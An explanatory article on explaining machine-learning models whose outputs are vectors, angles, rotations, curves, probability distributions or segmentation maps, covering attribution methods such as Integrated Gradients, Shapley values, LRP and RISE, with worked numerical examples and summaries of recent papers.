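# Explaining models whose outputs are vectors, structures, text or learned representations

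## What does it mean to explain an output that is not a single number?

Explainable artificial intelligence is the study of why a machine-learning model turns a given input, such as an image or a sentence, into the numbers it does. Most of its methods assume that the model returns one number. For example, a chest X-ray classifier might return 0.83 as the probability of pneumonia, and a doctor can ask which parts of the image raised that probability. An encoder, which is a network that maps an input to a vector, can turn the same X-ray into 512 numbers, none of which has a name. Samanta (2026), in *Grounded Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Drafting of Radiology Impressions Using Case-Based Similarity Search*, used such an encoder to find earlier chest X-rays that resemble a new one. The vector is useful because similar images have vectors that are close together. But nobody knows what its 37th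 entry measures, so a heatmap of the pixels that raised that entry would not help the doctor.

Researchers call such a vector a representation, or an embedding. It is the hardest kind of output to explain. Other outputs fall between an embedding and a single probability, such as several named quantities, an angle, a map with a label for every pixel, or a page of text.

### The number behind a heatmap

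The most common kind of explanation is feature attribution, which gives each part of an input (a pixel, a word, a blood value) a score for its contribution to an output. An attribution method needs a single number to explain, but a model's output usually isn't one. *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2022) calls the number being explained the explanation target. For a classifier with many classes, a common target is the probability of the class the model ranks first on the original image. That class stays fixed while the method alters the image, so that the target doesn't switch to another class partway through.

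Reducing a vector to one number in this way is called scalarisation. People do this so naturally with classifiers that few notice it, but they still have to choose which number to explain. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) generated images that a network would score highly for a class, using the class's raw score rather than its probability. Probabilities must sum to one, so an image can raise the probability of "dog" merely by lowering the scores of the other classes.

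### The base methods

Five methods recur in what follows. Write F for the explanation target, x for the input and xᵢ for its i-th feature.

The simplest method uses the derivative ∂F/∂xᵢ as the score. Simonyan and colleagues motivate it with a linear model, where the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any given image, and the derivatives are that function's weights. However, they describe the network only near that image. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so x gets a score of zero even though the output depends on x alone.

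Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the derivatives along a straight line that runs to the input from a baseline x′, an uninformative reference input such as a black image:

score of xᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with the baseline at 0, half of the line to x = 2 lies on the slope, where the derivative is 1, and half on the plateau, where it is 0. The average derivative is ½, and multiplying it by the distance, 2, gives a score of 1, which equals the rise in F. Integrated Gradients scores always sum to the target's value at the input minus its value at the baseline, a property called completeness.

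Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, arrived at a similar accounting from game theory. Their SHAP scores are Shapley values, a rule for dividing a payoff among players who cooperate, with features as the players. Start from the average prediction, when no feature is available, then reveal the features one at a time and record how much each one changes the expected output. The order matters, so the Shapley value averages over all orders:

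φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, S runs over the sets of features that leave out i, and v(S) is the expected output given only the features in S. The scores sum to the prediction minus the average prediction, so they satisfy completeness with the average prediction replacing the baseline's output. Lundberg and Lee showed that no other additive scoring satisfies completeness, gives zero to features missing from the input, and never lowers a feature's score when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. The sum has 2ⁿ⁻¹ terms per feature, so in practice people approximate it.

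Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how to divide it among the inputs. For example, with F = min(x₁, x₂), a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives x₁ the whole score of 1, because x₁ is the smaller variable along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each variable ½, because whichever one changes second raises the minimum from 0 to 1, and each is second in one of the two possible orders. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced Integrated Gradients, conceded that preferring one result to the other is "somewhat subjective".

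Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, runs backwards through the network. The last neuron starts with the output value as its "relevance", and each neuron k divides its relevance Rₖ among the neurons that feed it:

share of neuron i = Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

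where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and wᵢₖ the weight of its connection to k. If k has relevance 2 and its two inputs contributed 3 and −1, they receive 3 and −1, and the negative share marks evidence against the output. The total stays constant from layer to layer down to the pixels. When the contributions cancel to zero the formula divides by zero, so working versions modify it.

Masking methods need no access to the inside of the model. RISE, by Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, covers the image with many random masks, records F each time, and scores a pixel λ by the average output over the masks that left it visible:

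S(λ) ≈ [ 1 / (N × E[M]) ] × Σⱼ F(x ⊙ Mⱼ) × Mⱼ(λ)

with N masks Mⱼ, x ⊙ Mⱼ for the masked image and E[M] for the average share of a pixel that the masks let through. The result ranks the pixels but lacks completeness. A model that returned 0.7 for every image whatsoever would give every pixel a score of about 0.7.

These methods often disagree. In *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025) compare nine popular methods on one photograph of a bird, and the heatmaps differ widely. They infer that some of the methods must be unfaithful, meaning that their scores don't reflect what the output depends on. This inference assumes that there is one correct heatmap. The min example gives a reason to doubt that assumption, because two defensible rules divide the same total differently.

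### Deletion and insertion tests

Nobody knows the true scores for real networks, so researchers mostly test faithfulness by altering the input. In the deletion test of Petsiuk and colleagues, the experimenter removes pixels in order of their scores, highest first, and plots the class probability against the fraction removed. A steep early fall, which makes the area under the curve small, suggests that the heatmap is faithful. The insertion test adds pixels in the same order to an empty or blurred image, so a large area suggests faithfulness instead.

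The results of insertion and deletion tests depend heavily on what fills the missing pixels. A classifier may label an oval patch on a plain canvas as a balloon, so Petsiuk and colleagues insert pixels into a blurred copy of the image. For deletion they use a constant colour, since a good classifier can reconstruct a small blurred patch from its surroundings. Sundararajan and colleagues had already raised a more basic objection: the probability may fall only because the network wasn't trained on such damaged images. A good result is therefore evidence of faithfulness, but the test can't distinguish a bad heatmap from a model that handles unfamiliar images badly.

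Both tests also require a way to measure how much the output has changed. Subtraction works for a probability, but for other outputs someone has to choose a measure, and the choice depends on the kind of output.

### Four kinds of output

Some models return several numbers that each have a meaning. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, describe an idealised prostate cancer model that returns a patient's probability of death with treatment and without it. A question about one of these outputs can be answered by explaining that output alone. The target can also be a combination of outputs, such as the difference between the two probabilities, which is the effect of treatment. Suppose a patient's age adds 0.10 to the risk without treatment and 0.09 to the risk with it. Age then matters to both predictions but adds only 0.01 to the benefit of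 treatment. A single Shapley score per feature cannot blend the outputs, because Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026), in *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction*, proved that the Shapley axioms, extended to vectors, force a separate attribution for each output.

A structured prediction, such as an angle, rotation, map or box, consists of numbers that have meaning only together. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (Bin Zaqy and Bent, 2026) uses networks that predict the time of day from a photograph of a plant. Each network outputs two numbers, a sine and a cosine, and a fixed rule called the output decoder converts them to an angle on a 24-hour dial. The pairs (0.6, 0.8) and (1.2, 1.6) give the same time, so an attribution method applied to the raw pair can credit pixels for lengthening the vector, even though this doesn't change the prediction.

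To test how large this error can get, Bin Zaqy and Bent built synthetic images in which one half determines a vector's direction and the other half affects only its length. For directions in three-dimensional space, 72% of the total score in a standard type of heatmap fell on the irrelevant half when the network processed the two halves in separate branches. When a network processed both halves together, the error nearly vanished for most of the methods, although the two networks also differed in other respects. The 72% is therefore a poor guide to the size of the error in ordinary models.

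Adding the two coordinates together can hide a pixel's effect on the prediction. On the dial the sum is sin θ + cos θ, whose slope, cos θ − sin θ, is zero at 45°, or 03:00. If that is the predicted time for a photograph, a pixel that shifts the prediction slightly gets no credit. Bin Zaqy and Bent call this scalarisation loss and prove that every smooth, fixed scalar target has at least two points where this happens among the vectors of any given length. Subtracting clock times can also misstate how far a prediction has moved. A drift from 23:50 to 00:10 is 20 minutes round the dial, but subtraction gives 23.67 hours.

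Segmentation maps, which assign a class to every pixel, pose a different problem. Each coordinate has a meaning, such as "this pixel is road", but it describes only one pixel, and the user wants to know about the whole road. For object detectors, which draw boxes around things, *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) adapts the deletion and insertion tests by replacing class probability with the similarity between the detection being explained and what the model detects in the altered image.

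**Sequences.** A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and at each step it returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of one next word is a scalar, and Petsiuk and colleagues mention it as a possible target for explaining models that write image captions. One coordinate is therefore enough to explain one word but not a whole answer, partly because each later word depends on the generated prefix (the tokens the model has already written) as well as on the prompt. A model can also give the same answer in different words.

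When a model outputs a learned representation whose axes have no names, picking one coordinate to explain fails unless that coordinate happens to have a meaning. Lin and colleagues note that its meaning is generally unknown. This is because of how encoders learn.

### Where unnamed coordinates come from

An autoencoder consists of two networks trained together. The encoder turns an input into a vector, and the decoder reconstructs the input, as closely as it can, from that vector. This decoder is learned, unlike the output decoder of an angle model. After training, engineers typically keep the encoder and drop the decoder, as Crabbé and van der Schaar describe. Training aims to make the reconstruction accurate, and nobody specifies what any entry of the vector should stand for.

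Contrastive training does without reconstruction. In SimCLR, the method of Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, the computer makes two altered copies of every image in a batch by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. The encoder learns to give two copies of one image similar vectors and copies of different images dissimilar ones. The measure is cosine similarity, sim(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For copies i and j of one image the training loss is

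−log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σ over k ≠ i of exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ]

where z is the vector of a copy, k runs over all the other copies in the batch, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss separates near matches from the rest. The choice of alterations shapes the result. Crops of one photograph tend to share their colours, so with cropping alone a network could match them by colour and learn little else, which is why Chen and colleagues distort the colours as well.

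*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which applies the same idea to 400 million images paired with text from the internet. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. Training raises the cosine similarity of each true pair and lowers that of the mismatched pairs in the batch, so an image and a sentence become vectors that can be compared. Samanta's 512 numbers come from a CLIP encoder.

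CLIP's loss depends on the vectors only through their cosine similarities. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have similarity 0.6. Rotating both by 90 degrees gives (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6), which changes every coordinate but leaves the similarity at 0.6. The last step in each CLIP encoder before scaling to length one is a linear map, so an engineer could build the same rotation into both maps. The new model would have 512 different coordinates but identical similarities for every image and sentence. An explanation of coordinate 37 would change completely, even though the model would match images and sentences exactly as before. The argument is weaker for vectors taken from deeper inside a network, where nonlinear steps act on each coordinate separately and can give a single coordinate its own role.

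### What to explain instead

Anyone explaining the X-ray's 512 numbers has to choose what to explain before choosing a method. One choice is to reduce the vector to a single number by comparing it with a named concept. In *Expert-level detection of pathologies from unannotated chest X-ray images*, Tiu, Talius and colleagues (2022) trained a CLIP-style model on 377,110 pairs of chest X-rays and radiology reports. They compare an image with the prompts "consolidation" and "no consolidation" (consolidation is lung tissue filled with fluid or other matter) and turn the result into a probability. Every base method applies to that number, but the explanation covers only what the comparison picks up. If no suitable name is available, the comparison can be with the input's own original vector, as in the label-free feature importance of Crabbé and van der Schaar.

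A second choice is to explain each coordinate separately. This suits outputs whose coordinates have names. For the X-ray, it yields 512 heatmaps, and someone still has to decide how to combine them.

An explanation can also cover a pair of inputs. *CheXtriev* (2026), a system that retrieves similar chest X-rays, hides one anatomical region of the retrieved image at a time and records how far the image's cosine similarity to the query falls. This scores regions of the retrieved image while the query stays fixed. Second-order attribution scores pairs of features, such as a shadow in the query together with a shadow in the match.

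The remaining choice is to describe the vector itself, by splitting it into directions that people can name or by reconstructing an input from it. This describes what information the 512 numbers carry, and it can succeed without identifying which pixels the information came from.

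## Can one set of scores explain several outputs at once?

Suppose a model has two inputs and two outputs, f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + x₁x₂, x₂), and we want to explain its output at (1, 1) against a baseline of (0, 0). The output is (2, 1) at (1, 1) and (0, 0) at the baseline. Setting only x₁ to 1 gives (1, 0), and setting only x₂ to 1 gives (0, 1).

Shapley values average what each input adds over the two orders in which the inputs can arrive. For the first output, x₁ adds 1 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so it scores 1.5. The other scores follow in the same way:

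| Explanation target | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First output | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Second output | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of the outputs | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| First output minus second | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

If the target is the sum, the two inputs matter equally. If it is the difference, x₂ lowers the result. Both rows are correct, but someone who saw only the third row could not tell that x₁ has no effect on the second output.

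### Why the Shapley axioms keep outputs apart

Another possible approach is a rule that uses all the outputs together. Shapley's rule rests on four axioms. Efficiency is the game theorists' name for completeness. Symmetry gives equal scores to two features that add the same amount to every set of other features. The dummy axiom gives zero to a feature that never adds anything. Additivity requires the scores for a weighted sum of two models to be the same weighted sum of the two models' scores.

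In February 2026 Biccari and colleagues extended these axioms to models with m outputs by reading each equation as an equation between vectors, so every feature receives m scores. They proved that the only rule satisfying all four axioms applies the ordinary Shapley formula to each output separately. A feature's score for one output therefore cannot depend on its effect on another, which is not obvious from the axioms themselves.

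The proof starts from very simple games. In a unanimity game, a chosen set T of features earns a payoff of 1 when all its members are present, and otherwise earns nothing. Suppose the whole payoff goes to output k, so that it is the vector eₖ, with a 1 in position k and zeros elsewhere. A feature outside T never adds anything, so the dummy axiom gives it the zero vector. The features inside T are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them all the same vector a. Efficiency then requires |T| × a = eₖ, where |T| is the number of features in T, and therefore

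a = eₖ / |T|

This vector is zero in every position except k, so no credit goes to the other outputs. Every game is a weighted sum of unanimity games that are each nonzero in only one output, so by additivity the result holds for all games.

The same method works for the small model, whose first output is the sum of two unanimity games. One has a payoff of 1 when x₁ is present, and the other has a payoff of 1 when x₁ and x₂ are both present. Splitting each payoff equally among the inputs it requires gives x₁ a score of 1 + ½ and x₂ a score of ½, as in the table.

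Any rule that mixes outputs must therefore break an axiom, though different rules break different ones. Suppose someone thinks the two outputs are related and moves 0.1 of the second output's credit from x₂ to x₁. The scores become (1.5, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.9). They still sum to (2, 1), but x₁ now has credit for an output it cannot change. The dummy axiom alone doesn't rule this out, because x₁ does add to the first output. But in each of the unanimity games that make up the model, the three axioms other than additivity imply that x₁ gets no credit for the second output. A rule that produces these scores and satisfies those three axioms must break additivity.

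Another option is to score each feature by the length of its score vector. The lengths are 1.5 and about 1.12, which sum to 2.62, but the output vector moved a distance of √5, or about 2.24, so efficiency fails. If we explain that distance directly, each feature scores about 1.12 and the scores sum to the right total. But distances don't add when two models are added together, so additivity fails.

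### Is that a real loss?

A table with one row of scores per output suffices for many purposes. By additivity, the scores for any weighted sum of outputs are the same weighted sum of the table's rows. In the prostate cancer model, for example, subtracting the scores for the two risks explains the benefit of treatment without running the method again. The weights may also come from another vector, as in the inner-product targets used for representations. But the theorem shows that no single set of scores is enough for every question about the outputs. The small model suggests this is unsurprising, since x₁ and x₂ have equal scores for the sum but different scores for everything else.

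Explaining each output separately can miss a relation between outputs that no weighted sum can express. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (Koenen, Battistin and colleagues, 2026) discusses models that forecast a probability distribution over several quantities, such as the temperature at noon and at 1 p.m. A feature that affected only how closely the two temperatures move together, and not the forecast for either hour, would score zero in both hourly explanations.

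Under the theorem, someone can still explain that relation by defining a number that measures it and computing ordinary Shapley values for that number. But they must identify the relation beforehand, because no combination of the hourly scores will reveal it. Biccari and colleagues say explicitly that they have not shown joint explanations to be impossible in general.

Their experiment tests whether training one network for several outputs distorts the explanations. They used data on 15,931 people to predict age, a metabolic risk score and sex from blood and clinical measurements. One network for all three took 89 seconds to train, against 249 seconds for three separate networks. The shared network explained 62% of the variance in age, compared with 65% for the separate one. Feature importances were nearly the same under both approaches, with cosine similarities of 0.97 to 0.99 for the three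 outputs. This suggests that sharing a network does little to distort explanations, at least on this dataset, but it doesn't test the theorem, which rests on a proof.

### When the raw outputs are not the prediction

Scoring each output separately makes sense only if each output is meaningful by itself. The networks that estimate the time from plant photographs output a sine and a cosine, which give a time only when taken together, so an explanation of the sine alone doesn't explain the predicted time.

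Bin Zaqy and Bent describe such a model in two steps. The network turns an input x into a vector z, and the decoder π turns z into the prediction π(z). A null direction is a direction in which a small change to z leaves the prediction as it was. For the decoder that scales a vector to length one, π(z) = z/‖z‖, the derivative is

Dπ(z) = (I − ppᵀ) / ‖z‖, where p = z/‖z‖

The matrix I − ppᵀ removes the part of a vector that points along p and keeps the part at right angles to it. Its only null direction is therefore the radial one, along which z gets longer or shorter. The part it keeps is tangent to the circle or sphere of possible predictions, so the operation is called the tangent projection.

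Suppose a network returns z = (0.6, 0.8), with the sine first. Brightening one pixel changes z at a rate of (0.3, 0.4), and brightening another changes it at a rate of (0.4, −0.3). The first change only lengthens the vector, while the second turns it and so changes the predicted time. If the explanation target is the sum of the two coordinates, the first pixel scores 0.7 and the second 0.1, so the pixel that doesn't affect the predicted time ranks first. Projecting the rates onto the circle's tangent direction at z, (0.8, −0.6), gives scores of 0 and 0.5 instead.

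Explaining raw coordinates has another odd consequence. Multiply the network's output by a positive factor c(x) that varies from image to image but equals 1 for the image under study. Every prediction stays the same, on every image. Yet the gradient of a target s changes by

⟨z, ∇s(z)⟩ × ∇c(x)

so two models that always agree can produce different heatmaps. Bin Zaqy and Bent prove that the gradient is safe from all such rescalings exactly when ∇s(z) is at right angles to z. Any target computed from the decoded prediction meets this condition. They call the general requirement, that an explanation should ignore null directions, decoder invariance.

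Decoder invariance does not reduce scalarisation loss, the other defect of a fixed scalar target. A smooth function on a circle or sphere has blind points where it reaches its highest and lowest values, because a small step from there in any direction along the surface leaves the function unchanged to first order. A weighted sum of coordinates has exactly two blind points on each sphere, and a smooth function of a three-dimensional rotation has at least four.

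This argument doesn't apply to clock time, but only because clock time jumps at midnight and so isn't continuous on the whole circle. Its derivative is well behaved everywhere, so a single angle can have a signed score without blind points. The same approach doesn't work for directions in space or rotations. For these, Bin Zaqy and Bent compute a response for every output coordinate, apply the tangent projection at each place in the image, and rank the places by the length of the resulting vector. This method, which they call using the full differential, keeps every direction in which the prediction can move. However, the lengths don't show which way a pixel pushes the prediction and, as in the small model, they don't satisfy completeness.

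### Projecting along the whole path

Integrated Gradients adds up derivatives along a path from a baseline to the input, so the scores depend on where along that path the tangent projection happens. Running the method on the sine and cosine separately and projecting only once, at the end, can give a nonzero score to an input that affects only the length of the output vector.

Bin Zaqy and Bent show it with the function

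f(a, b) = eᵇ (sin a, cos a)

Here a is the predicted angle and b affects only the length of the vector. Let the path run straight from (0, 0) to (π/2, 1). The vector starts as (0, 1) and ends as (e, 0). Early on the path, raising b lengthens a vector that points almost entirely along the cosine axis. At the end of the path, the cosine axis is the tangent direction, and a larger cosine means a smaller angle. The endpoint projection therefore mistakes the early lengthening for a turn backwards:

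score of b = −e × ∫₀¹ eᵗ cos(πt/2) dt ≈ −2.56

The score of a is about 5.28. The two scores sum to e, or about 2.72. Nobody wanted to explain this quantity, which is the length of the first vector times the length of the last times the sine of the angle between them.

Direct angular Integrated Gradients instead takes the derivative of the decoded angle at every step of the path. The derivative with respect to b is zero throughout, so b scores 0, and a scores π/2, which equals the change in the angle. The method follows the angle continuously to avoid the jump at midnight, so a path that winds once round the dial counts as a full turn. This version of completeness holds only for angles on a circle.

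### Do decoder-aware heatmaps find better pixels?

Ordinary Grad-CAM heatmaps did badly on the synthetic images where half the picture provably cannot affect the prediction. Grad-CAM combines the feature maps of a late layer, weighting each by the target's average gradient. For angles, 50% of the score fell on the irrelevant half, which is no better than chance. For directions in space, it was the 72% already mentioned, although that test used only 30 images. With the tangent projection, at least 99.9% of the score fell on the relevant half in every task. The mathematics guarantees this result, so it is a check on the measurement and gives little evidence of how the projection performs on real photographs.

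A follow-up experiment is closer to real networks, where the same features often influence both direction and length. Bin Zaqy and Bent fed the branch that sets the length a growing share of features from the relevant half, and left the other branch unchanged. They trained 35 networks and compared the share of the score that each method placed correctly. The tangent projection's lead fell from 63 percentage points with no sharing to 40 points when 90% of the features were shared, so sharing reduced the error in this design but didn't remove it.

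For real photographs they used deletion tests and measured how far the prediction turned. A larger turn is better. These are the results for Grad-CAM, with the sum of the output coordinates as the ordinary target:

| Task | Coordinate sum | Full differential |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction, 10% of pixels deleted | 4.5° | 6.5° |
| Object pose from six output numbers, average over deletions | 48.9° | 63.0° |
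| Object pose from four output numbers, average over deletions | 47.8° | 56.6° |
| Time of day, four different networks, average over deletions | 2.10, 0.94, 0.65 and 1.10 h | 1.58, 1.32, 1.94 and 0.73 h |

The gaze networks were trained on MPIIGaze, a dataset for estimating where a person is looking. Over five training runs, deleting 10% of the pixels moved the prediction 44% further with the projected heatmaps, but this advantage was gone by 70% deletion. These networks scale their output to length one, so there was no radial error to remove, and the gain must come from reducing scalarisation loss.

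The pose experiment separates the two defects more directly. The networks take photographs of objects from the PASCAL3D+ dataset and return six numbers, which a decoder turns into a rotation matrix. Bin Zaqy and Bent also tried the sum of the matrix's nine entries, which is decoder-invariant but still a single number. It scored 49.2°. The full differential beat the raw sum by 14.1° and the invariant sum by 13.8°, so removing null directions gained almost nothing, and nearly all the improvement seems to have come from keeping all the directions of movement. I am not sure that keeping them explains so much of the improvement, if only because the two scalar heatmaps had their negative values set to zero and the full one did not.

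The comparison using quaternions, a standard encoding of rotations as four numbers, shows how much the results depend on such details. With Grad-CAM, the full differential beat the coordinate sum by 8.8°. But LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that weights each image location separately and drops negative gradients, did better than projected Grad-CAM even with the plain coordinate sum. Bin Zaqy and Bent also built a projected version of LayerCAM, which differed from the ordinary one by less than 0.1°. With a larger network, the Grad-CAM gain was similar in size, but one of the five training runs showed the opposite effect and the result was inconclusive.

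For time of day, the projection helped Grad-CAM on two networks and hurt it on the other two. Projected LayerCAM outperformed the ordinary version on all four, though the comparison used only one trained copy of each network. Direct angular Integrated Gradients, the method with the cleanest theory, moved the predictions by 6.2 to 8.4 hours, within about two minutes of the ordinary version.

Invariance and deletion scores can rank targets in opposite orders. In a smaller test on 100 plant images, the two decoder-invariant targets came last of six on deletion, at about 1.6 hours, and the cosine on its own came first, at 2.9 hours. A gradient describes a tiny change to the image, whereas a deletion test removes at least a tenth of it, so a heatmap that is accurate for tiny changes can still predict the effect of deletion poorly. The main reason to attribute through the decoder is that the scores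 then refer to the prediction. It has no clear advantage for finding influential pixels. On one gaze network, covering patches of the image and measuring how far the predicted gaze turned did better at every deletion level.

### Curves

A survival model returns a curve S(t), the probability that a patient is still alive at time t. *SurvSHAP(t)* (Krzyziński, Baniecki and colleagues, 2022) treats each time as a separate output, as the later theorem requires, and computes Shapley values for each one. Each feature gets its own curve, and at every time these curves sum to the patient's survival probability minus the average survival probability.

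One test of the method used 1,000 simulated patients, with one feature that raises survival at first and lowers it later. In a random survival forest, which averages many decision trees, that feature's curve changed sign for 95% of the patients. In a Cox model, the standard statistical model of survival, it never did. The Cox result is correct, because in a Cox model of this kind a feature multiplies the risk by the same factor at all times, so the model cannot represent the reversal. However, the curve for a feature that was pure noise also changed sign for 48% of the patients in the forest, so a sign change alone is weak evidence of a real reversal.

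The shape of a curve also needs careful interpretation. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026) points out that converting hazards to survival probabilities creates time-dependent effects that were not there before. The hazard is the momentary risk of death. Suppose a risk factor permanently doubles the hazard from 0.1 to 0.2 per year. Survival is then lower by 9 percentage points after one year, 25 after seven and 5 after thirty, even though the factor's effect on the hazard is constant. Krzyziński and colleagues partly allow for this by also dividing each score by the total size of all the scores at that time.

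To rank features, they integrate the absolute value of each curve over time. A feature that raises survival by 0.1 for five years and lowers it by 0.1 for the next five gets an importance of 1. Without the absolute value it gets 0, which is its effect on the expected number of years lived in that decade. This signed total is a weighted sum of outputs, so it keeps the Shapley axioms, but it hides large effects that cancel out over time.

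*A Hilbert-Valued Functional Decomposition Framework for Explaining Time-Dependent Outputs* (Langbein, Koenen and colleagues, 2026) generalises this choice of weights. It replaces the score at time t with a weighted combination of the scores at all times s, using a function K(t, s) that encodes which times belong together. If K links each time only to itself, the result is SurvSHAP(t). For a single prediction, the new scores are computed entirely from the old ones, so K adds a judgement about how times are related but no further information about the model.

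Other recent work deals with patients who are measured repeatedly. *DynSurvX* (2026) scores the whole history of a measurement as one feature, then divides the history into intervals to show when the measurement mattered. *DynSHAP* (2026) replaces individual measurements with values predicted from the remaining ones, which gives the model more realistic histories than random replacements would.

### Probability distributions

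In *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions*, Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues (2024) object to explaining each class separately, because a classifier's probabilities must sum to one. If the separate scores are on the log-odds scale, adding the features one at a time can produce intermediate sets of numbers that are not probability distributions.

Their remedy is to redefine adding two distributions as multiplying them class by class and rescaling the result to sum to one. If the starting prediction is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) and one feature contributes (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), the prediction becomes (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). If a second feature contributes (0.25, 0.5, 0.25), the products are 0.125, 0.125 and 0.0625, and rescaling gives (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). A feature with no influence contributes the uniform distribution. Each contribution, which they call a Shapley composition,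 updates the prediction like evidence in Bayes' rule.

Noé and colleagues prove that Shapley compositions are the only scores that satisfy linearity, symmetry and efficiency under this kind of addition. That may look like the joint explanation that Biccari and colleagues ruled out, but the two theorems agree. Taking logarithms of ratios between the probabilities turns the new addition into the ordinary kind. With three classes, two coordinates suffice:

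(1/√2) × log(p₁/p₂) and √(2/3) × log(√(p₁p₂)/p₃)

A Shapley composition is the result of computing ordinary Shapley values for each of these coordinates and converting back. But the scores no longer sum to the change in any class's probability.

In an example with three species of iris, petal width and petal length had the longest contribution vectors, 1.27 and 1.02, compared with 0.36 and 0.28 for the sepal measurements. A vector's direction shows which species the feature favours. Petal length moved the prediction towards *versicolor* and had almost no component for or against *virginica*. With ten classes there are nine coordinates, so the reader has to choose which two or three to plot.

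These examples don't show that working with ratios can give too much weight to changes in very unlikely classes. Cutting a class's probability from one in a million to one in a billion is a thousandfold change, so it produces a far longer vector than turning a 60–40 split between two leading classes into 40–60, although most users would care more about the second change. Noé and colleagues present their experiments as proofs of concept, and their algorithm assumes that the features are independent.

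For forecasts of continuous quantities, Koenen and colleagues explain entropy, a measure of how uncertain a distribution is. They define three versions: the uncertainty of each output alone, the uncertainty of each output once the earlier ones are known, and the uncertainty of all the outputs together. Return to the temperatures at noon and 1 p.m., and suppose that each has a normal distribution with variance 1. A feature with two equally likely values sets the correlation between them to either 0 or 0.8. A correlation of 0.8 lowers the joint entropy by

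−½ × log(1 − 0.8²) ≈ 0.51

in natural-log units. The average over the feature's two values is half that reduction, so on a day when the correlation is 0.8 the feature scores about −0.26 for the joint uncertainty. It scores 0 for each hour alone. In the second version it scores 0 for noon and −0.26 for 1 p.m. given noon, and Koenen and colleagues prove that these step-by-step scores always sum to the joint one. Taking the hours in the opposite order would put the −0.26 on noon instead, which is why they restrict the method to outputs that come in a natural order.

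## How are segmentation maps and detected objects explained?

A segmentation network for street scenes returns a score for every class at every pixel. With 20 classes, a photograph of 1,000 by 500 pixels gives ten million scores, and someone has to choose which of them to explain. An object detector returns a list of boxes with class probabilities, and the probability being explained can disappear when the image is altered. If a mask covers part of a dog, the detector may return a shifted box, two boxes or none, and the new list doesn't show which box, if any, corresponds to the original one.

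### Averaging over a region

The usual explanation target for a segmentation is the average score of one class inside one region:

F(x) = (1/|R|) × Σ over j in R of fⱼ(x)

Here R is the region, for example the pixels that the model labelled "rider", |R| is the number of pixels in it, and fⱼ(x) is the probability of "rider" at pixel j. R can also be a whole road, one car or a single pixel. The region and the class stay fixed while the image changes. *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation* (Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues, 2019) used this target to apply gradient methods to segmentation networks, and the other base methods can explain the same target.

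Averaging over a region lets opposite effects cancel. Suppose a region has two pixels, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 for "rider", and covering a nearby bicycle changes them to 0.7 and 0.8. The average is 0.75 before and after, so the bicycle seems irrelevant even though it affected both pixels.

### Which surroundings does the model need?

A heatmap for the rider region often highlights little besides the rider. Hoyer and colleagues wanted to know what else the network relies on, so they designed grid saliency, which looks for the smallest part of the surroundings that preserves the prediction. It starts from an image in which only the object is visible and a constant colour covers the rest. A mask M, with values between 0 and 1, then restores parts of the surroundings. The method searches for the mask that minimises

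λ × Σ M + (1/|R|) × Σ over j in R of max( fⱼ(x) − fⱼ(x_M), 0 )

where x is the original image and x_M the partly restored one. The first term puts a price on every restored patch, at a rate set by λ. The second is the average loss of class probability in the region, and it ignores any pixel whose probability rises. In the bicycle example the first pixel loses 0.2 and the second loses nothing, so hiding the bicycle costs 0.1 and the search has a reason to restore it. If the model recognises the object without any surroundings, the mask stays empty.

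Hoyer and colleagues tested grid saliency on images with a known bias. Each image shows a handwritten digit, with one texture behind the upper half and another behind the lower half. In the strongly biased version, a particular texture appears if and only if a particular digit does. Networks trained on these images segmented that digit worse when the textures were random, so they had learned the bias. More than 90% of grid saliency's score for the surroundings fell on the half with the biased texture, compared with about 50% for three gradient methods, which is the share expected by chance. One of the three was a form of Integrated Gradients that lacked completeness because it discarded signs and did not multiply by the distance from the baseline.

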